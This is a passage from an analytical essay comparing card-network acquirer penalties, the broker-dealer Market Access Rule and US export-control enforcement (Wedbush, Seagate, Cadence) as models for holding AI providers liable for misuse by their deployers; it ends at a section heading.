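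The acquirer does have a contract with the network. Mastercard licenses the banks that use its network and requires each acquirer to ensure that its merchants follow the rules (Mastercard, 2025). The acquirer writes those obligations into its merchant agreements, and the network can charge, audit or expel an acquirer for what a merchant does. The Paypers' *MasterCard Reinforces Need For Compliance With Rules Prohibiting Use Of MasterCard Systems* (2004) describes a bulletin reminding banks that Mastercard could suspend them, terminate them or make them absorb the cost of illegal transactions.

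These rules needed no legislation because banks accept them as a condition of using the network, and an acquirer that could not offer Visa or Mastercard would have little to sell. The network can also collect without going to court. Under Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025), it can debit an acquirer's account to compensate issuers for some kinds of merchant fraud. An acquirer that Mastercard holds responsible for a leak of card data has 30 days to appeal to Mastercard itself, which charges $5,000 to consider the appeal and allows no further internal appeal.

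A model provider roughly corresponds to the acquirer and a deployer to the merchant. But AI providers have no equivalent of a card network that could cut them off, so a comparable scheme for AI would probably need a statute and a regulator.

### Visa's ratio of fraud and disputes

In 2025 Visa merged its separate fraud and dispute programmes into a new version of the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP). Under the older programmes, a merchant with more than 1,000 disputes in a month, amounting to more than 1.8% of its sales, paid $50 per dispute immediately and a $25,000 review fee from the seventh month, according to Chase's *Visa Dispute & Fraud Monitoring Programs Guide* (2022). Under VAMP, Visa first assesses all of an acquirer's merchants together, and charges much less per dispute.

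Visa calculates the ratio each month from payments made without the card present, which are mostly online:

VAMP ratio = (fraud reports + disputes) ÷ settled transactions

A fraud report is a notice from the issuer to Visa that a payment was fraudulent. A dispute is a formal attempt to reverse a payment because of fraud or another problem, such as goods that never arrived. One payment with a stolen card can therefore count twice, once as a fraud report and once as a dispute. Visa does not count disputes that the merchant settles through certain early-resolution services, or fraud reports that the merchant rebuts with a specified kind of evidence.

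Visa measures the ratio in basis points, each of which is one hundredth of one percent. Both acquirers and merchants have thresholds:

| Whose ratio | Visa's label | Threshold in basis points | Charge per fraud report or dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquirer | Above Standard | 50 to just under 70 | $4 |
| Acquirer | Excessive | 70 or more | $8 |
| Merchant | Excessive | 150 or more in most regions | $8 |

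On 1 April 2026, Visa cut the merchant threshold from 220 to 150 in the United States, Canada, the EU and the Asia-Pacific region. The threshold was already 150 in Latin America, and remains 220 in Visa's region for Central and Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa. In most regions, an acquirer or merchant must have at least 1,500 reports and disputes in a month to cross a threshold. The merchant threshold applies only if the acquirer is below both of its own thresholds.

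Visa's public overview lists these thresholds but not the charges, so the amounts in the table come from companies that pay the charges or pass them on. Crowdfund Insider's *How Visa’s VAMP Program Affects Merchants and Acquirers* (2025) gave the charges as $5 and $10, but Visa has since reduced them. The $8 charges began in October 2025 and the $4 charge in January 2026. Visa gives first-time offenders a three-month grace period.

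An Excessive acquirer owes $8 for each report and dispute only at merchants whose own ratio is at least 50 basis points, according to the processor Checkout.com's *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*. PayPal's *Fall 2025 Release Guide* (2025) gives the same minimum for the $4 charge and says that merchants with fewer than five reports and disputes are exempt. Visa bills the acquirer, which may recover the money from the merchants that raised the ratio, according to TabaPay's *The Next Phase of Visa's VAMP initiative*. PayPal tells its merchants that it will pass the charges on to them.

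What a merchant pays can therefore depend on the acquirer's other customers. For example, a merchant with 100,000 transactions and 1,400 reports and disputes a month has a ratio of 140 basis points. There is no charge for this merchant if its acquirer's ratio is below 50 basis points, but the charge is $11,200 a month if the acquirer's ratio is 70 or more.

The charge does not depend on fault either. *The fraud report is a third ledger* (Berryman, 2026) gives the example of 3-D Secure, a system in which the issuer checks the customer's identity during an online purchase. If the issuer confirms the customer's identity and the payment turns out to be fraudulent, the issuer bears the loss and cannot raise a fraud dispute. But it must still report the fraud to Visa, and the report counts against the merchant. The charge is also the same for a $10 payment as for a $5,000 one, so it has little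 connection to the size of the harm.

Because the programme counts all disputes, it also covers lawful conduct. An honest shop with slow deliveries can raise its acquirer's ratio just as a fraudulent one can. Fabara (2025), writing for Visa in *New security program refresh takes aim at payments fraud*, explains that counting all disputes gives merchants a reason to examine the quality of their products and marketing.

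The scheme needs a steady supply of reports that link each problem to a merchant. Issuers have to provide them, and cardholders have good reason to complain because they want their money back. Nobody gives AI providers a comparable count for each deployer. A regulator that wanted to charge providers by a similar ratio would first have to create that count and decide what qualifies as a transaction.

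### An acquirer just over the limit

Suppose an acquirer handles 10 million online Visa transactions a month, with 72,000 fraud reports and disputes. Its ratio is 72 basis points, so it is Excessive. Suppose also that 52,000 of the reports and disputes are chargeable because they come from merchants whose own ratios are at least 50 basis points.

Three of those merchants are like the one above, with 100,000 transactions and 1,400 reports and disputes each. All three are within the merchant limit. But if the acquirer drops them, its own ratio falls below 70:

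| | Before | After dropping three merchants |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions | 10,000,000 | 9,700,000 |
| Fraud reports and disputes | 72,000 | 67,800 |
| Ratio in basis points | 72.0 | 69.9 |
| Chargeable reports and disputes | 52,000 | 47,800 |
| Charge for each | $8 | $4 |
| Monthly charge | $416,000 | $191,200 |

Dropping the three merchants saves $224,800 a month. Only $33,600 of that is the charge on their own reports and disputes. The other $191,200 comes from paying $4 instead of $8 for each report or dispute involving the other merchants.

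If the acquirer earns 15 cents per transaction, each of these merchants brings in $15,000 a month and incurs $11,200 in charges, so each is profitable on its own. The acquirer still drops the merchant because keeping it raises the rest of the acquirer's bill. If the acquirer passes all the charges on, dropping the merchant saves money for its other merchants, who might otherwise leave. The acquirer therefore has a reason to refuse lawful customers in addition to the fact that it receives only a small share of the value they create.

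The acquirer has better options in principle. It could keep all its merchants and help them prevent just over 2,000 reports and disputes, less than 3% of the total. That would reduce actual fraud or improve service to customers. It could also sign new merchants with 350,000 transactions and only 350 reports and disputes, which would lower the ratio to 69.9 without preventing any fraud or disputes.

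Dropping the merchants may not prevent any fraud or disputes either. Suppose the merchants move to another acquirer of the same size whose ratio is 30 basis points. That acquirer's ratio rises to about 33, well below the threshold, and the same 4,200 reports and disputes continue every month with no charge.

### Evidence that the programme reduces fraud

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of whether VAMP has reduced fraud. Fabara, writing in May 2025 before the charges began, lists the programme's aims as less fraud, less friction for consumers and less work for Visa's clients, but gives no results. In October 2026 Berryman was still asking merchants who had adopted 3-D Secure whether their fraud reports had fallen, or only their disputes.

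There is better evidence that the programme has increased monitoring. PayPal requires merchants that exceed the threshold to submit an improvement plan within 15 days. PayPal's *Fall 2026 Release* describes a new tool that shows merchants' VAMP ratios, with weekly and monthly trends, to the merchants and to PayPal's staff. A merchant that sees its ratio rising may be able to fix the cause before its acquirer decides to drop it.

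Even a fall in acquirers' ratios would be hard to interpret. Acquirers can lower them by exchanging merchants, as in the example, or by adding safe ones. Merchants can also settle more complaints through early-resolution services, and Visa leaves those complaints out of the count. That may be good for customers, but it doesn't mean fewer things went wrong. A convincing test would have to follow fraud across the whole network, including at the merchants that acquirers dropped, and compare it with what would have happened without the charges.

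### Illegal and brand-damaging sales

Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7 prohibits merchants from submitting, and acquirers from passing on, any transaction that is illegal or that Mastercard, in its sole discretion, thinks may damage its goodwill. A sale must be legal under the laws that apply to the cardholder and the issuer as well as the merchant, so it can break the rule even if it is lawful where the merchant is based. Mastercard also bans products it considers "patently offensive" and without serious artistic value, such as images of non-consensual sex and bestiality. The ban extends to anything else it finds unacceptable.

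Mastercard may charge an acquirer that breaks the rule $200,000 for each merchant involved. If the acquirer can show by clear and convincing evidence that the violation began less than 80 days before Mastercard's notice, Mastercard may instead charge $2,500 for each day of the violation. An acquirer that can prove a violation began 30 days before the notice would owe $75,000, while one with poor records could owe $200,000 for the same conduct.

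Mastercard enforces the rule through its Business Risk Assessment and Mitigation programme. Police, government agencies, copyright owners, industry groups and members of the public can refer a merchant. If Mastercard identifies a violation, the acquirer normally has five business days to respond, or two if the case came from the authorities. It must provide the merchant's application and contract, monthly sales figures, a plan for fixing the problem and the results of the background check it ran before accepting the merchant.

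Acquirers can reduce the penalty by monitoring. Under a voluntary scheme, they hire an approved firm to watch their merchants' websites continuously, including areas open only to members. On a penalty of $200,000, the discounts that Mastercard may give would leave the acquirer owing these amounts:

| What happened | With approved monitoring | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| The acquirer or its monitoring firm found the violation, and it stopped before Mastercard identified it | $0 | $0 |
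| Mastercard found the violation, and it stopped within two business days | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Mastercard found the violation, and it did not stop within two business days | $200,000 | $200,000 |

Unlike a knowledge standard, this gives an acquirer a reason to look for violations. Suppose an acquirer expects two violations a year, and that Mastercard would find both and the acquirer would stop each within two days. Without monitoring, the acquirer would pay $300,000. If a monitoring firm caught one of them first, the acquirer would pay $50,000, so monitoring would be worth up to $250,000 a year to it. A similar partial safe harbour could work for AI providers, with smaller penalties for those that check their customers properly.

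But an acquirer earns the discounts only by catching violations, not by keeping lawful merchants, so an acquirer that wants to protect itself will tend to decide doubtful cases against the merchant.

### The shared list and higher fees

A merchant that loses its account could apply to another acquirer. To make this harder, Mastercard runs a shared database called MATCH (Mastercard Alert to Control High-risk Merchants). Acquirers search it before they accept a merchant, and add merchants they have terminated for certain reasons. For example, an acquirer that drops a merchant under Mastercard's programme for auditing suspected fraud has five days to add the merchant to MATCH.

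An acquirer could not easily claim ignorance of a listing, because Mastercard asks to see the acquirer's search results if the merchant later causes trouble. Mastercard can also list a merchant while still investigating it. It deletes the entry if it clears the merchant, but other acquirers may have turned the merchant away by then. A shared list of banned AI deployers would make it harder for a fraudster to move between providers, but an honest deployer that a provider listed by mistake would find it just as hard to move.

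In the fraud audits, the acquirer has 15 days to contest a preliminary finding. If Mastercard confirms the finding and announces the merchant's name to other members, an acquirer that continues to serve the merchant becomes responsible for valid chargebacks (reversed payments) for a year. This is close to a knowledge standard, but the acquirer cannot avoid liability by failing to investigate, because Mastercard informs it of the finding.

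Mastercard also charges more for risky kinds of business instead of excluding them. Its special registration programme includes sellers of adult content, gambling, cryptocurrency and high-risk securities. In 2026 it raised or introduced three fees for such merchants in most regions: $1,000 a year, two cents per transaction, and 0.1% of the transaction amount. A merchant with 10,000 sales a month at $50 each would pay $9,400 a year, or about 0.16% of its revenue. That would probably drive out few honest firms, but it would hardly deter a fraudster. The fees depend on the merchant's line of business and not on its record, so a careful seller pays the same rate as a careless one.

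### Adult games on Steam and itch.io

In July 2025 Valve, which runs the online games store Steam, removed some adult games and banned content that might break the standards of its payment processors or of the card networks and banks behind them. 404 Media's *Steam Bends to Payment Processors on Porn Games* found that most of the removed games it saw had themes such as incest. Valve explained that keeping the games could have led it to lose payment methods, which would have stopped customers from buying its other games too. It did not answer 404 Media's question about where developers could read the processors' standards in more detail.

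Later that month itch.io, a store for independent games, removed adult content from its search and browsing pages. The Australian campaign group Collective Shout had been pressing payment companies over such games. The store, which used PayPal and Stripe as its processors, also suspended Stripe payments for adult content. By 1 August it had begun to relist the free adult games, according to GamingOnLinux's *Mastercard release a statement about game stores, payment processors and adult content* (2025).

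Mastercard denied responsibility. It said it had not evaluated any game or required restrictions on game sites, and that it allows all lawful purchases but requires merchants to have controls against unlawful ones. But Valve said Mastercard had refused to talk to it directly and had instead contacted processors and their acquiring banks. According to Valve, the processors rejected its policy of distributing games that are legal to distribute, citing Rule 5.12.7 and the risk to Mastercard's brand.

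Much of both accounts could be true. Mastercard's rule can have an effect without Mastercard evaluating a game or contacting a store, because the acquirer faces the penalty and has to guess what Mastercard would find unacceptable. Neither company mentioned an actual penalty, so the threat of one may have been enough. Mastercard's claim that it allows all lawful purchases is harder to accept, because Rule 5.12.7 also covers lawful sales that might damage its brand. PC Gamer's *Mastercard deflects blame for NSFW games being taken down* points out that the removed games were legal in the United States, although some may have broken laws elsewhere.

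The rulebook that Mastercard (2022) published three years earlier already contained a Rule 5.12.7 on illegal or brand-damaging transactions. The campaign, or a warning from Mastercard to the banks, therefore seems more likely than a rule change to explain why processors began applying it more strictly when they did.

Payment processors had already put similar pressure on AI companies. 404 Media reported that they forced Civitai and Tensor.Art, two sites where people share AI models, to remove some adult content. Sellers of adult games still had some alternatives, since the International Game Developers Association recommended two other payment companies, Verotel and CCBill, which accept major credit cards.

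## Broker-dealers: firms answerable for the orders their customers send

A broker-dealer is a firm that trades securities for customers (as a broker) or for itself (as a dealer). Under the main American rule on customers' orders, regulators can penalise a broker for lacking precautions, without proving that any customer broke the law. Card networks, by contrast, charge an acquirer for what its merchants do, even if the acquirer was careful.

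### Trading under a broker's name

Only registered broker-dealers can be members of a US stock exchange, so everyone else has to trade through a broker-dealer. Each order carries a code that identifies the broker-dealer, which is legally responsible for all trading under its code.

By 2010 many hedge funds and trading firms were sending orders electronically under a broker's code, with little involvement from the broker. In "direct market access", the orders passed through the broker's systems on their way to the exchange, while in "sponsored access" they bypassed those systems. Customers could trade faster and more cheaply this way, and keep their strategies confidential.

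Some brokers applied no checks to sponsored orders before they reached the exchange, a practice known as "naked" access. These brokers might not know what customers were doing under their code, and some accepted customers' assurances that they had controls of their own. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The SEC feared that such errors could endanger the broker's finances and spread to other markets.

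### What the Market Access Rule requires

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010. It requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange. For example, a hedge fund might send an order to sell short 10,000 shares at $20, meaning that it would sell borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. The broker's controls should:

- compare the $200,000 order with the fund's remaining credit limit
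- reject the order if its price or size looks like a mistake, or if it seems to be a duplicate
- confirm that it meets any legal condition that applies in advance, such as having reasonable grounds to believe that the shares can be borrowed
- confirm that the fund may trade this security and that the person sending the order has permission to use the system.

These checks are fast because they mostly compare an order with a number or a list. Manipulation is harder to catch. In "layering", a trader who wants to buy 500 shares cheaply first places many sell orders, intending to cancel them. When the price falls, the trader buys the shares and cancels the sell orders. Any one of those orders could be legitimate, so a broker usually has to look at the pattern across orders. The SEC therefore requires brokers to monitor for manipulation after trades and to ensure that their surveillance staff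 receive immediate reports of completed trades.

The controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A broker may delegate specific checks to a customer only if the customer is also a registered broker and is better placed to carry them out, usually because it is closer to the person trading. Some firms argued that exchanges were better placed to run certain checks. The SEC let brokers use the exchanges' tools but kept the brokers responsible. It waived most of the checks for brokers that only forward orders between exchanges to get the best price, because another broker has just performed them.

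Each broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. *Market Access Rule*, a summary of examination findings by FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, describes periodic testing as the basis for this certification.

The controls need only be "reasonably designed", and the SEC expects them to vary with a broker's customers. The standard is therefore close to negligence, and a broker whose reasonable controls miss a manipulator has not broken the rule. Unlike negligence, however, the rule does not require anyone to suffer a loss, so a broker with no controls breaks it even if all its customers are honest.

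### Wedbush's anonymous traders

Wedbush Securities, a Los Angeles broker, was one of the five largest firms by trading volume on the Nasdaq exchange. About 50 customers with sponsored access traded an average of 10 billion shares a month under its code. Some of these customers had thousands of traders, many of them overseas. The SEC (2014) found in its order against Wedbush that the company ran background checks only on the customer's principals when it opened an account.

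About 80% of the sponsored customers used trading software that Wedbush did not own, and these customers could change the risk settings or switch them off. Wedbush collected emails from the software companies falsely stating that Wedbush had exclusive control of the settings. In April 2011, before the rule took effect, Wedbush learned that a large customer was using a type of order it had not authorised, and told the software company to close the route. In November, Wedbush found that the customer had reopened the route.

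Exchanges also sent Wedbush daily reports of possible wash trades, in which the same person is effectively both buyer and seller. If a trade involved two trader codes, a senior executive generally assumed the traders were independent. If it involved only one, Wedbush asked the customer firm, which often replied that the trade was an error or not a wash trade, and sometimes did not reply.

Wedbush's annual review was also inadequate. On a Friday in March 2012, a compliance officer asked two internal auditors to examine five areas of the business. Their report, dated the following Monday, had one page on high-frequency trading and did not mention the Market Access Rule. The firm's president then certified that the firm complied with the rule.

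Wedbush admitted wrongdoing, agreed to hire an independent consultant and paid a penalty of $2,447,043. Most of the findings concern missing controls, and the SEC did not have to prove that any of the suspicious trades were manipulative. But part of the case did depend on what customers had done. The SEC found that Wedbush itself had broken the short-selling rule, because customers had sold shares short without first making sure they could borrow them.

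The penalty was small compared with the business, at about 1.4 cents per thousand shares traded over 18 months. The two executives in charge of the division had received $415,000 in bonuses, based partly on its profits, and together paid just over $85,000 to settle, according to the SEC (2014).

NYSE Arca, a stock exchange, also penalised Wedbush in 2019. According to the NYSE, Wedbush agreed to a censure and a $1 million fine, and the charges again included a lack of controls to detect wash trades. They also covered "marking the close", trading at the end of the day to influence a share's closing price.

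### Supervising staff and reporting suspicions

The NYSE Arca case also included a failure to supervise Wedbush's own president and the accounts he managed. The duty to supervise is older than the Market Access Rule. Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the SEC can sanction a broker that fails to reasonably supervise a person under its supervision who breaks securities law. Unlike the Market Access Rule, this provision applies only if someone has committed an underlying violation.

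The Act gives the broker a defence if it meets two conditions. It must have had procedures, and a system for applying them, that could reasonably be expected to prevent and detect the violation as far as practicable. It must also have carried out its duties under those procedures and that system, with no reasonable cause to believe that people were ignoring them. A good manual therefore does not satisfy the defence by itself. Wedbush's manual prohibited wash trades, but the company often did not require customers to turn on the setting that blocked such trades.

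A similar defence could give AI providers a safe harbour, shielding them from penalty if they take specified precautions. The second part would matter most, because a provider could easily publish a strict usage policy and then ignore reports of violations. But a provider has much less power to direct its deployers than a broker has to direct its staff.

Anti-money-laundering rules also require brokers to report suspicious transactions to the US Treasury. From July 2011 to January 2013, Wedbush filed two reports about possible wash trades or prearranged trades and none about layering, although exchanges had repeatedly warned it about both. Reporting lets a broker act on a suspicion without dropping the customer, so brokers may exclude fewer honest traders under a duty to report than under a penalty for each missed violation. But this duty conflicts with Hamdani's proposal to notify customers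 and let them appeal, because a broker is not allowed to tell a customer that it has filed a report.

### When investors sue the broker

Since a Supreme Court decision in 1994, private investors who lose money through manipulation have been unable to sue a broker merely for aiding a trader's securities fraud. They have to show primary liability, meaning that the broker itself committed a violation.

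Harrington Global Opportunity Fund, a hedge fund, sued the brokerage arms of several banks over alleged spoofing by their customers. Spoofing means placing orders with no intention of completing them, in order to move the price. In February 2022 a federal judge in New York dismissed the fund's claims about short selling but let the spoofing claims continue, according to A&O Shearman's *Southern District Of New York Dismisses Securities Short Selling Claims Against Broker-Dealers* (2022).

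In September 2023, the judge again refused to dismiss the spoofing claims. According to Warshaw Burstein's *Broker-Dealers Can Be Held Primarily Liable* (2023), she held that a broker can be primarily liable if it was "reckless in not knowing" that its customers' trades were manipulative. Recklessness is an extreme departure from ordinary care, so this standard falls between negligence and knowledge. It gives brokers less reason to avoid looking for problems than a standard requiring actual knowledge would.

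Warshaw Burstein, which represents Harrington, overstates the decision by presenting it as a warning to all brokers. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, and another judge could disagree about the law. The case has since become harder for Harrington. The fund dropped its claims against TD Bank's brokers in October 2024, according to Law360's *Harrington Global Opportunity Fund, Limited v. BofA Securities, Inc., et al*. *Hedge Fund Says Expert Loss Isn't Fatal To Spoofing Case* (Hill, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the court had excluded the fund's damages expert, and units of Bank of America and Canadian Imperial Bank of Commerce (CIBC) were asking it to end the case.

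In a second case at a similar stage, a New York federal judge in March 2026 allowed the drug company Quantum BioPharma to pursue most of its spoofing claims against the brokerage arms of CIBC and Royal Bank of Canada. *BioPharma Spoofing Suit Against Canadian Banks Proceeds* (Perera, 2026) reports that the judge found it plausible that the scheme had occurred and that the banks had been reckless. The alleged scheme ran from January 2020 to August 2024. Quantum BioPharma (2026) attributes it to the banks "and/or their customers", so the case may turn out to concern the banks' own trading.

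### What the rule cost

When the SEC adopted its Market Access Rule, it predicted little extra cost for brokers that already managed their risks prudently. In 2011 three trade groups asked for more time to build the systems for some of the financial checks, and the SEC (2011) extended part of the deadline. Their request suggests that the work was substantial for some brokers, but does not show how much it cost.

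The rule's clearest effect was to make naked access illegal. Customers could still send their own orders but had to accept checks that might slow them down slightly, a much smaller loss than being shut out of the market. The practice continued even after the rule took effect in July 2011, since many of Wedbush's customers could still change their own risk settings.

In late 2011 Wedbush's executives decided to accept no more customers like the one with thousands of anonymous traders, because of the compliance risk. They dropped that customer almost a year later, in October 2012. Any honest traders at that firm would have lost their access through Wedbush because of what their colleagues did. But a broker that cannot identify the people trading under its code has good reason to refuse them, so this was not clearly over-exclusion.

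Counting small brokers would be a poor way to measure the rule's cost, because the number of American brokers was already falling before 2010, and mergers and lower commissions also reduce it. A better test would compare brokers that offered sponsored access with similar brokers that did not, before and after the rule.

### Whether an AI provider is the cheapest preventer

In 2023 US senators proposed a similar duty for AI companies in the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, which Congress did not pass. The bill would have made providers liable when people used their tools to violate securities law, unless the providers had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation.

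The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes the bill because it thinks liability should fall on whoever can prevent a violation most cheaply. A securities firm that uses a general-purpose model has compliance staff who know the law. Even an individual can pay a lawyer for advice about one planned activity, whereas the provider would have to guard against every securities violation. Cato also expects regulators and investors to pursue the provider first because it is richer and better known. It acknowledges that one clearly liable party could make cases cheaper to resolve, but thinks the worse incentives would outweigh this.

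The comparison with brokers mostly supports Cato when the user is an honest firm. An order states the security, price and quantity, and many of the rules it might break are written in similar terms, so a broker can often check the order against them. The broker also works in one industry and has to know its law. A model provider often knows neither what a customer is using the model for nor which rules apply. Even when it knows both, it may lack the facts to tell whether a rule is being broken. For example, it cannot tell whether "The fund returned 9% last year" is fraudulent in an adviser's newsletter without reliable accounts for the fund.

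However, brokers could not always see their customers' trading clearly either. Wedbush let orders bypass its systems and did not know who many of the traders were. The SEC required brokers in that position to take control. A legislature could require financial firms to tell a provider what they do and which licences they hold before getting access to its model. The provider would then know which rules applied, but still not whether the fund had really returned 9%.

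Cato's argument is weaker for deliberate fraud because it assumes that the user wants to comply. The test alone would never make a gatekeeper liable for fraud, but Kraakman also asked whether penalties deter the wrongdoer, and they may have little effect on someone overseas. Before the Market Access Rule took effect, for instance, a Latvian trader reached US markets through two of Wedbush's customers and manipulated share prices using other people's brokerage accounts. The SEC won only a default judgment against him.

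The Cato Institute also objects that the bill would treat a provider as having the state of mind that securities law requires, even if the provider did not have it. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, interpreted the bill as proposing strict liability, although the exception for reasonable precautions would make it closer to negligence. Either standard would be stricter than the one in the Harrington case, where the fund has to show that the brokers were at least reckless. It would be odd to make a model provider liable more easily than a broker, which usually knows much more about what its customers are doing.

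Cato's test can give different answers for different violations. The SEC divided the work by task when it let brokers delegate some checks to firms closer to the trader and exempted brokers that only forward orders. An AI law could likewise leave a licensed adviser to verify its own figures, and require the provider only to confirm the adviser's identity and licence and to respond to credible reports of fraud.

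## Export control: sellers punished for where their goods end up

Governments use export controls to decide which goods, software and technical knowledge may go abroad, and to whom. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Many of the buyers that concern BIS are foreign armies and their suppliers, which American courts can rarely punish, so the law puts most of the burden on the seller. An exporter's liability for its customer usually depends on what the exporter knew, whereas a card acquirer can owe money for a merchant's fraud no matter how careful it was.

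### When a sale needs a licence

Under BIS's *§ 736.2 General prohibitions and determination of applicability*, an exporter's obligations depend on what the item is, where it is going, who will ultimately use it and what for. Supporting a weapons project, such as through financing or freight forwarding, can also break the rules.

Suppose an American manufacturer wants to export an industrial laser. It looks up the laser on the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) control list, which gives the reasons for controlling it, and then checks a chart to see whether those reasons require a licence for the destination country. Even if they do not, the manufacturer may need a licence because the buyer is on the Entity List, a BIS blacklist of foreign organisations, or will use the laser to build missiles.

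The required level of fault varies. The ban on sending a controlled item to a restricted country does not mention knowledge, so a manufacturer can break it by misreading the country chart. The ban on supplying a prohibited user or use applies only to those who do so "knowingly". This division makes sense, because a seller can look up the item and the country, but the customer knows far more about how it will use the item. Similarly, a model provider can check where a deployer is based, but has to infer the deployer's purpose from what the deployer says and does.

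General Prohibition Ten comes closest to tiered liability. It forbids anyone to sell, finance, store, transport or service an item knowing that somebody has violated, or is about to violate, the export rules in connection with it. Suppose the manufacturer lawfully sells its laser to a distributor, which resells it without a licence to a missile laboratory. If the manufacturer finds out and then repairs the laser, the repair is a violation. A bank can also violate the prohibition by financing a deal despite signs that something is wrong, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

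A ban on continuing to help matters more for AI than for lasers. A laser manufacturer may never hear from its customer again after the sale, but a model provider serves each of the deployer's requests, so it can always withhold further help.

### Knowledge and red flags

The export rules define knowledge of a circumstance broadly, to include "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence", according to the text reproduced on NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a law school blog. BIS can infer that awareness from evidence that a company consciously disregarded facts or wilfully avoided learning them. In the example of the sham investment adviser, the provider learned of the fraud after three months, from a client's letter. Under the export definition, it might have counted as knowing earlier if its staff had seen signs that fraud was highly probable and had chosen not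 to ask.

Under BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, exporters should look for "red flags", meaning abnormal circumstances that suggest an improper user, use or destination. Examples include a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, a customer who offers cash for something very expensive, and a customer who names a freight forwarder as the final destination.

If there is no red flag, the exporter can generally rely on what the customer says without verifying it. If there is one, the exporter must inquire and then reconsider all the information it has. It may go ahead if the customer has a satisfactory explanation. Otherwise it should refuse the order, or send the information to BIS and wait. An exporter that goes ahead despite an unexplained red flag risks being found to have had "knowledge" of any violation that follows.

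The guidance also warns companies not to "self-blind", for instance by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use a product. BIS usually treats such a policy as a reason for a heavier penalty. It can also attribute an employee's knowledge to the company, so managers cannot protect themselves by making sure that only the sales team knows awkward facts.

This method only partly removes exporters' incentive not to look. They must not block information that would normally reach them, but they have no general duty to seek more unless there is a red flag. The American rule for brokers is stricter because it requires them to monitor trading even when nothing looks suspicious.

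For AI, the effect of this method would depend largely on what information the provider is treated as having received. Its servers process every request, but its staff may read none of them. Suppose a deployer registers as a bakery and then sends thousands of requests about moving pension savings. If text on the provider's servers counts, the provider has a red flag and must inquire, which comes close to a duty to monitor. If only what employees have seen counts, the provider mainly has to respond to complaints.

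Deleting traffic immediately would raise the same question, since it might protect customers' privacy or let the provider avoid learning about misuse. Storing it for longer has commercial drawbacks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) acknowledges that requiring customer data to be kept for 30 days for its Fable 5 model carried "real costs" with customers, although it helped the company investigate misuse.

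Following the method does not guarantee protection. BIS (2004) proposed a safe harbour that would have incorporated the red flags, and wanted to delete a disclaimer that the guidance "does not change or interpret" the regulations. The guidance still has the disclaimer and contains no safe harbour. A careful exporter therefore has good evidence in its favour, but cannot be certain that BIS will accept its inquiries as sufficient.

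### Seagate's sales to Huawei

The largest standalone administrative penalty that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had imposed by 2023 was against a company that had openly sold to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. BIS had put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, and in August 2020 it extended the controls to certain goods made outside the United States. A seller then needed a licence if it knew that a listed Huawei company was involved in the deal and if the factory that made the goods, or a major part of that factory, was the direct product of specified American technology.

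Only three companies made hard disk drives. Two of them promptly and publicly stopped selling to Huawei, according to BIS (2023). The third, Seagate, announced in September 2020 that it would continue. It became Huawei's only source of drives, extended the company more than $1 billion in credit, and in March 2021 agreed to a deal for over 5 million drives.

Between August 2020 and September 2021, Seagate broke the rule 429 times, involving about 7.4 million drives worth $1.1 billion. It admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $300 million, or about $40 per drive. It also accepted several years of audits and a suspended five-year denial order. Such an order can stop a company from exporting any item that BIS regulates, so for a manufacturer like Seagate it could be worse than the fine.

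Seagate knew who was buying its drives, but whether the rule covered drives made abroad was a harder question. Simpson Thacher (2023) describes the case as one of the first major enforcement actions under a complex set of restrictions. After the settlement, the head of BIS's enforcement office warned exporters to examine their entire manufacturing process for American technology.

The fine was more than twice BIS's estimate of Seagate's net profit from the sales. By itself, a fine of exactly twice the profit deters a company only if it expects BIS to catch it at least half the time. The audits and the threatened denial order add to the deterrent. Seagate's public announcement made detection much more likely than it would be for a company that hid its sales.

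### Cadence and the military university

Cadence Design Systems, a Californian company, sells software and hardware for designing computer chips. One of its customers was China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which is under military leadership. BIS put the university on the Entity List in February 2015 because it had used American components in supercomputers believed to support nuclear weapons simulations. Cadence's export control officer emailed staff the same day that sales to NUDT would now need a licence.

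Cadence kept selling to the university under an alias, Central South CAD Center (CSCC). In May 2015 Cadence's head of sales in China told colleagues to call the customer "CSCC" in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive", according to the Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*. Cadence's Chinese staff installed equipment on the university's campus. Some of those involved in the sales earned commissions on them, and some hid the customer's identity from Cadence's compliance staff.

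Cadence ended its relationship with CSCC in September 2020 but agreed to transfer CSCC's contracts to Phytium, a closely linked chip company. BIS did not put Phytium on the Entity List until April 2021, but it still counted two transfers to Phytium as violations because they involved software and technology that Cadence had already exported illegally (BIS, 2025). General Prohibition Ten covers this type of conduct. A model provider would do something similar if it closed a fraudster's account and then let the fraudster's business partner take over the same application.

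In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to a criminal conspiracy charge and to settle BIS's civil case. Export Compliance Daily (2025) counts 61 civil violations. BIS's penalty was $95 million and the criminal penalties were nearly $118 million, but BIS and the criminal prosecutors each gave credit for part of what Cadence paid the other, so the combined total was just over $140 million. That is about three times the $45.3 million value of the exports to CSCC.

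Cadence's compliance officer identified the problem on the first day, but the sales continued for more than five years. A know-your-customer check is therefore of little use if the staff who deal with the customer have a financial reason to defeat it. The same could happen at a model provider whose sales staff earn commission on large deployers. Attributing employees' knowledge to the company gives its managers a reason to watch for staff who defeat the checks.

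### Credit for confessing

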